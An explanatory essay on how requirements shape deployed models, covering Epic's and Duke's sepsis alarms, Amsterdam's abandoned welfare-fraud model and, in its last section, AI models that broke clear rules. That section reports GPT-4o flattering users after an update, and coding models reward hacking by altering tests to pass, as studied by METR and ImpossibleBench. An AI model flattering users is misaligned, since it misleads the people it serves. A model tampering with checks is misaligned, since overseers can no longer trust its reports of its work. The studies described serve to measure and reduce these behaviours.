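Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model combines facts from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic trained it on records from three health-care organisations. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis in those records by billing codes and dated the onset to when clinicians intervened. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped test the model, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

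Epic's fact sheet gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan's hospital, using sepsis criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and found an AUC of 0.63. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and roughly one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model caught a patient whom a clinician had missed in only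 7% of the sepsis cases, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A low threshold would explain many of the false alarms, but not the missed cases, since a higher one would have missed more. It also cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

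The different definitions are a better explanation. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Cull's patients came from elsewhere, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. But the model may well have done what Epic built it to do, in which case the requirement was clear but wrong for a hospital that wanted early warning.

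### Learning that a doctor is already worried

A definition tied to billing or treatment causes a further problem, which an invented patient can illustrate:

| Time | What happens | Consequence for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The patient arrives with a fever and a fast pulse | An alarm now could tell staff something new |
| 11:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and a lactate test | The orders enter the record, where a model can use them |
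| 11:05 | The doctor orders antibiotics | Sepsis starts here if treatment defines it |
| 12:00 | Blood pressure falls and the patient meets the official criteria | Sepsis starts here under SEP-1 |
| Weeks later | The hospital bills for sepsis | The patient becomes a case in the training data |

Suppose the alarm sounds at 11:30. Under the SEP-1 definition, it is half an hour early and counts as a success, even though the doctor ordered treatment at 11:05.

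A model trained on such records will learn to treat orders for cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics as strong predictors of sepsis, because doctors place them when they suspect it. Researchers call this label leakage. Epic's first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Billing codes can also mislabel the patients who most need an alarm. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the hospital is unlikely to bill for it, and the training data will show that the patient never had it.

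Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The typical antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. The researchers then cut off the model's scores at three different points:

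| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order for a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, Epic's model did no better than guessing. Leakage is only part of the reason, because less information is available earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of Epic's loss could have come from the harder task, and the rest is consistent with the model relying on doctors' suspicions.

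### Epic changes its definition

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. Version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), an Epic spokesperson said sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition" and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model. But Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before that model's release, so Epic could have tested the model against it.

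Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, while version 1 ran silently alongside it. Version 2 had higher AUCs at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

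Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop in performance when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This may be the stricter test, because a lactate order was often the earliest sign at Michigan that doctors suspected sepsis. Version 2 probably depends less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but it is unclear how much less.

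False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

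The improvement cannot be credited to the new definition alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and began to recommend training on each hospital's own records. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the target when they compared cost with illness. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* calls the local training a major shift. All four health systems in the 2026 study had trained the model locally, so their results don't show how version 2 would perform without that training.

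By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### What Duke settled before it wrote code

Duke's clinicians proposed their project in October 2015, after earlier alerts had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team began by looking for the cause of poor sepsis care. Medicare's SEP-1 measure requires a "bundle" of tests and treatments within three and six hours. Staff at Duke often provided individual items from the bundle but often failed to complete the follow-up.

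A group of clinicians from several fields then agreed on a definition that a computer could apply. They kept it close to SEP-1 and chose the threshold and time window for each sign. Applying it to the hospital's records showed that 68% of sepsis cases began within 24 hours of arrival in the emergency department, so they decided to start in that department. After that, the team developed a model to predict whether a patient would meet the definition in the next four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

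The team designed the workflow alongside the model and gathered requirements from staff before writing code. Doctors in the emergency department already had too many alerts, so specially trained rapid response nurses would receive the sepsis alerts instead and phone the doctor in charge. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and set the threshold with that limit in mind. Clinical leaders cared more about avoiding false alarms than about knowing how the model reached its scores. Before the launch in November 2018, the system ran silently for three months, and clinical leaders checked 50 high-risk cases.

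This took more than two years and about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. The team still had to change the process after launch, when it found that nurses were phoning a charge nurse who was supposed to pass messages on to the bedside nurse. The team had them call the bedside nurse directly instead.

It also did not keep doctors' suspicions out of the model. Sepsis Watch uses antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, which Duke's team chose deliberately because they improved its predictions. This is less of a problem at Duke than it would be for an alarm meant only to catch missed cases. If a doctor has ordered antibiotics but nobody has given them, an alert is late as a diagnosis but still useful to the nurse who is checking the bundle. Duke's team found this use, which goes beyond early warning, by studying the workflow.

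### Did patients at Duke do better?

Sendak and colleagues reported no outcomes from after the system's launch. They gave figures for March to August 2018, before the launch. In that period, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received the antibiotics, lactate test and culture due within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, cites figures from this period as evidence that the system led to improvements, although it notes that they predate the launch.

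The team planned to compare patients before and after the launch, with completion of the treatment bundle as the main outcome. The registry entry, copied in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. The study had no simultaneous comparison group, so any other change in sepsis care during those months could affect the result.

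The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says that Duke has doubled its three-hour bundle compliance since the launch. This cannot refer to the 51% in the earlier paper, because doubling that would exceed 100%. It presumably refers to Duke's quarterly reports to Medicare, which may cover different patients and requirements. The claim is encouraging, but without the underlying numbers or a comparison with other hospitals, it is weak evidence of what the software contributed. Hospitals have other reasons to improve compliance. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, notes that Medicare has added SEP-1 to a programme that links payment to performance.

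Better compliance may not save lives, either. 2 Minute Medicine's *Sepsis performance measure implementation not associated with clinical outcomes improvement* summarises a study of 54,255 patient visits before and after SEP-1 took effect. The share of patients who had a lactate test within three hours rose by 23.7 percentage points, but mortality hardly changed. Compliance, like cost in the health-care programme, is easy to count but can change without a matching change in what people care about.

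A marketing case study, *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, advertises a 31% reduction in mortality. Such a figure needs a careful comparison to support it, because a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find milder cases, and the death rate among its sepsis patients will fall even if nobody's treatment improves. In January 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reported that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after the University of California, San Diego launched its own alarm. The San Diego researchers described this as the first such result, to their knowledge, for a deep-learning model in use, so they evidently knew of no comparable result from Duke.

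The evidence that the model's predictions work elsewhere is better. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on past records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health in Ohio and found AUCs from 0.91 to 0.96. The research team included Sepsis Watch's developers, some of whom had written software licensed to companies or owned shares in one. The study measured how well the model ranks patients by risk, but did not test whether using it left them better off.

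Duke's outcome evidence is therefore too weak to show that Sepsis Watch saved lives, let alone that early clarification did.

### How close is the match?

Epic's version 1 has faults, but it has been through more outcome studies. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on it went live, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after study relied on billing codes and may have counted more mild cases in the later period. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of a sepsis alert for doctors and pharmacists, and Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the trial's findings as favourable to Epic. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which Epic's model did not lead to faster antibiotic treatment. An alarm that predicts poorly might still help if it prompts someone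 to act, so prediction scores alone cannot show which system is better for patients.

The scores are hard to compare as well:

| | Epic version 1 | Epic version 2 | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in training | Billing codes | Sepsis-3 | Criteria close to SEP-1 |
| Who settled it | Epic | Epic, with advice from doctors at several organisations | Duke's clinicians |
| Outside test | Michigan, 2021 | Four health systems, 2026 | Summa Health, 2025 |
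| Part of the visit covered | Whole stay | Whole stay | First 36 hours |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.91–0.96 |

Sepsis Watch has the highest scores, but it also had the easier test. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The score also depends on the definition of sepsis: over whole visits, version 2 scored 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under SEP-1, and 0.94 is well within Sepsis Watch's range. Sepsis Watch's apparent lead over version 2 could come entirely from where and how researchers tested the two systems.

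Version 1 is different because it did much worse than version 2 on the same patients at the same hospitals. Its billing-based definition is a plausible cause. If someone at Epic had asked at the start what the alarm was supposed to be earlier than, the company could have exposed the problem by checking whether scores rose before doctors placed their first orders. Kamran and colleagues later did this check using times already stored in hospital records. Epic's switch to Sepsis-3 suggests that a company can repair a definition after release, although hospitals used the flawed one for years before then.

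These two cases cannot show how much Duke gained by settling its definition first. Duke also trained on local data, built for its own emergency department, gave a nurse responsibility for every alert and had strong support from senior leaders. Any of these might have helped a model with a worse definition. Sendak and colleagues suggest a larger trial that would randomly assign hospitals or other groups to use Sepsis Watch. That could show whether the whole package helps patients, but to isolate the effect of the early agreement, researchers would need to change only the definition and keep the nurses, data and model the same.

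## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, specified with care and abandoned

Duke's clinicians agreed on what their sepsis alarm should look for, and the hospital put it into use. Amsterdam's welfare department took similar care over Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that needed closer investigation, but abandoned it after a pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on applicants' records, which European privacy law prevented it from sharing.

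When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of the MIT Technology Review story. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check.

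Amsterdam had good reason to be careful when it began work on the model in 2019. That year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021.

### What the city settled before the pilot

The city's documents set a fairly clear goal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* summarises it as investigating fewer applicants but rejecting a larger share of those investigated. The model also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone overpaid has to repay the money, rather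 than catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

| Matter | What the city decided |
|---|---|
| Measured target | Whether an application is "investigation-worthy", learned from 3,400 past investigations |
| Permitted data | 15 items, including assets, past benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality, age or postal code |
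| Type of model | One that lets staff see how each item affects an applicant's score |
| Fairness measure | The share of people wrongly flagged should be the same in every group |
| Human checks | One employee reviews each flag, a second investigates and a third decides on the benefit |
| Outside review | Bodies including the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which both approved |
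| Consultation | Three meetings with the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their representatives |

The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and published a description of it in the government's public register of algorithms. After the Participation Council objected, the city used fewer variables and dropped age.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists four goals for the pilot: detect unlawful applications more effectively, wrongly flag a smaller proportion of people, reduce bias, and make decisions easier to explain. The list includes no numerical targets for these goals.

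### Which wrongful flags count as unfair?

"Fair" has several reasonable meanings, and the city had to choose one. Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the first version of the model that show how much the choice matters. Scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group, they give these counts:

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
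| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Nothing to investigate, whether flagged or not | 530 | 403 |

The same counts lead to four different measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who are flagged | 35% | 53% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants who are wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 14% | 18% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who are flagged | 26% | 44% | Non-Dutch |
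| Share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged | 40% | 33% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure because an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the fourth as too focused on the model's efficiency.

To meet the city's standard, the model would have to wrongly flag 137 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 instead of 177. But 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application would therefore still have a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant. As long as the groups differ in this way and the model wrongly flags anyone, it cannot equalise both the number of wrongful flags per 1,000 applicants and the chance that a faultless application is flagged.

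The city's definition was therefore clear and defensible, but someone who cared most about the risk to a blameless applicant could still call the result unfair. In its *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, makes the related point that quantitative fairness methods alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination.

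### Correcting the first version

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the data had not prevented this, presumably because some of the permitted data differs between groups.

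The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 out of 100 non-Western files and 40 out of 100 Western ones as investigation-worthy. If each of those 60 non-Western files counts as five sixths of a file, and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, the totals become 50 and 50. Doing the reverse for the Western files gives 50 and 50 as well, so nationality no longer predicts the label. (These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted the weights in the same directions.)

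The reweighting worked on the old applications. People with Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

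The city's measure did not capture some harms. Flags on Dutch applicants were already more likely to be wrong than flags on other applicants, and this gap grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes any bias harder to detect.

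### The bias reverses

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

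The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight on performance because it draws on detailed counts supplied by the city, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Neither account includes a direct comparison, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and the two never screened the same applications.

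The two accounts of the model's bias may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The model may well have been biased against women, but 1,600 applications were probably too few to be sure.

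### Labels from past investigations

The model learned from cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. If they or the investigators had been harder on some groups, the model could learn to do the same. Reweighting changes how much each label counts but does not correct wrong labels.

The city also admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, which left an ambiguous requirement at the centre of an otherwise careful specification. A forgotten document, an honest mistake about savings and a deliberate fraud might all deserve another look, but they are different things to predict. The city could have addressed this early by having several investigators label the same files separately and discuss any disagreements.

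Even with agreed labels, the city would have learned nothing about applications that nobody had investigated. To learn about those, it would have had to investigate a random sample, subjecting more innocent people to the intrusion it wanted to reduce.

The training cases were unrepresentative in another way. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off for flagging was therefore too low in the pilot, and that raising it could easily have fixed the excess flags. Anyone could have spotted this mismatch in the city's own figures before launch by asking whether the training cases resembled everyday applications.

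### What changed between the test and the pilot

Lighthouse Reports does not attribute the reversal in bias to a single cause. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those who applied a year or two earlier, or the reweighting may have gone too far.

Another possibility, which nobody appears to have tested, is that the investigators behaved differently in the pilot. In the earlier test, they rechecked old applications and nothing depended on their answers. In the pilot, they judged live applications, as they had under the old system, and the pilot's bias ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' had. If investigators were more willing to clear women and Dutch citizens in live cases, more of the flags on those groups would have counted as wrong, whether the model or a caseworker had done the screening.

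Better definitions could not have ruled out this kind of change. The city had defined and measured wrongful flags and met its standard on the old applications. It needed a trial on new applications to find out whether that result would last. The result did not last, and the city needed a longer trial to find out why.

### A disagreement that was clear from the start

The strongest objections to Smart Check were about whether the city should use such a model at all. City staff first presented it to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls that the council distrusted it from the start. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council told the city to stop.

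openresearch.amsterdam records three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as risk factors, thought the use of personal data disproportionate, and worried about algorithms being used on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city could remove age, and did. It could not answer the second objection by improving the model, because that one rested on how rare fraud is.

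The council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. If caseworkers flag about 7 applicants in every 100 and only 3 have committed fraud, at least 4 of the 7 have not, however good the screening is. The city could reply that some of those 4 have made mistakes that would later put them in debt. Both sides could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the intrusion was worthwhile.

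Van der Vliet and other advocates also wanted the city to deal with different problems, namely the rising cost of living and the distrust that recipients face. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check.

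By March 2022, the consultation had therefore made the disagreement clear to everyone, more than a year before the model scored a live application. But the council could only advise, and the city went ahead. Elected city councillors might have settled the matter by vote, but they heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as what kind of profiling is justified are political or ethical and cannot be reduced to a checklist.

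The same dispute continues at national level. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions. Amnesty International calls for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to stop using them in the meantime (Van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) sets out legal and scientific arguments for people who want to challenge these algorithms.

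### Was stopping a success?

De Koning had liked that the city was willing to find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. On that view, the process succeeded. The city looked for bias before launch, tried to correct it and tested the result on a limited number of people. When the model fell short, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. Facebook, by contrast, kept rewarding angry reactions for about two years after its researchers had warned of the harm.

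The project cost roughly €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and some colleagues thought the city could have spent the money on more personal contact with the people it wanted to reach. But if stopping the project prevented similar harm, the cost was small compared with the damage the childcare benefits scandal did.

How much credit the criteria deserve depends on which one led to the city's decision to abandon the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot, the model had failed to reduce investigations or improve on caseworkers, two goals the city had set in advance. But according to the city's research platform, the project ended because the city could not meet a condition about preventing unintentional and unwanted discrimination "with certainty".

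No learning system could satisfy that condition. The Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, had explained in *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) that tests can detect discrimination but never rule it out. A condition that every model fails cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. Applying it leads to the same answer the Participation Council gave, but only after the city has built and tested the model.

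A more useful criterion would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it. On the assumptions used above for men and women, a pilot would need about 6,400 applications, four times as many as the city had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference. De Koning and others on the team had asked for more time, perhaps another 12 months, which might have been enough. A longer pilot would also have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might be treating them unfairly, and Groot Wassink said a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify.

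The criterion should also have included a baseline to compare the model with. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by stopping, the city chose to return to caseworkers, whom it had itself found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

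## Clear rules that AI models did not follow

Amsterdam checked its welfare model against the fairness standard it had chosen, and stopped the project when the model fell short. OpenAI also had a clear standard when it updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025, but it did not test the update against that standard. The update caused the chatbot to flatter its users, who numbered about 500 million each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

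OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company first released it in May 2024 and later expanded it to 63 pages. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that OpenAI wanted the expanded version to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter people or agree with them to win their approval). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the rule against sycophancy and contrasts it with the company's decision to launch.

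OpenAI said the behaviour was unintended and withdrew the update within days. It did not defend the update as another reading of its rule, though it can be hard to tell support from flattery. Other clauses in such documents may have several reasonable readings.

### A thumbs-up in the training signal

OpenAI has to train its models to follow the rules it publishes. In one stage of that training, the company gives a model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Other signals can therefore override the rule against flattery, depending on how much weight each one has.

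The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to quit a job to sell an unpromising gadget, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on the user ratings.

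| Weight on users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frankness |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | Frankness |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattery |

The main signal gives the frank answer the same lead in the last row as in the first, but it has less weight in the last. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing users, either one would look harmless alone, but together they would make the pleasing answer score higher than the frank one.

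OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up has the same weakness as the comments that Facebook counted as meaningful, because it records a reaction in the moment. Someone may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it a month later.

All of this is OpenAI's own explanation, which it called an early assessment. Neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal.

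### A launch without a test for flattery

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experts spend time with the model, checks for safety problems and tries the model on a small number of users. The April update generally did well on the automated tests, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. The company gave favourable metrics more weight than a few people's impressions.

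The trial with users was a weak check because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had used in training. A model trained to get thumbs-up will tend to do well on that measure. The experts' impressions were more independent of the training signal, so there was good reason to take them seriously.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

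Testing for flattery would have been possible. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to results quoted by Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that only required an overall rate below 10% would have approved this model without noticing the topics where it did worst.

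Clarifying the word "sycophantic" would have helped OpenAI only if it had led someone to write a test for sycophancy. The company similarly wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that goals need strong evaluations behind them. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when other measures look good.

OpenAI says that changing the system prompt quickly removed much of the harm, so a clear instruction at the time of use did change what the model did. But the company still withdrew the model.

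### Does it help to forbid cheating?

The effect of instructions is easier to measure in coding, because a program can check whether a model followed them. Models that write code often learn from automated tests, and they sometimes reward hack, meaning they score well on a test or training signal in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model might tamper with a test instead of fixing the fault that the test exposed.

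METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks but in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) summarises the findings and says the models showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour. If so, restating what users wanted would have told them little. Because the rates differ more than 40-fold between the two sets of tasks, no single figure describes how often a model cheats.

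*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether better instructions help. The researchers took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test demands 3. A model that follows the written task must fail the altered test, so any pass counts as cheating. The researchers told the models to follow the written task if the tests contradicted it.

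They made 103 short problems in this way from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, and 349 larger ones, involving real software projects with many files, from SWE-bench. They wrote four versions of the instructions, all of which told the models not to modify the tests:

1. Follow the written task and pass all the tests.
2. Follow the written task, with no mention of passing the tests.
3. Look for flawed tests and explain them, because correct code matters more than passing them.
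4. Stop on finding a flawed test, explain it, and do not write code just to get past it.

| Tasks | Model | Cheating with looser instructions | Cheating with the strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Larger projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Larger projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

On the short problems, the wording greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. The first version is a poor requirement because it asks for two things that cannot both be done. The second version dropped the demand to pass all the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. They cheated less when the instructions also covered what to do about a bad test, so adding a missing requirement worked in this case.

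The same kind of instruction reduced cheating much less on the larger projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell by 12 percentage points, which is too large a drop to be chance. Claude Opus 4.1's fell by 5 points, which could be chance. GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks after the researchers had told it exactly what to do.

Some of these passes may have been honest mistakes. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 said its code kept the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. But misunderstanding cannot explain most of the cheating by the Claude models. On the larger projects, over 79% of it involved changing the tests, which every version of the instructions had forbidden.

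### Making the rule easier to follow

The strictest instructions told models to stop if they found a flawed test, but the experiment gave them no way to do so. They had to complete a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they received a report of which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let models end the task at once by submitting a phrase asking for human help. On the larger projects, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

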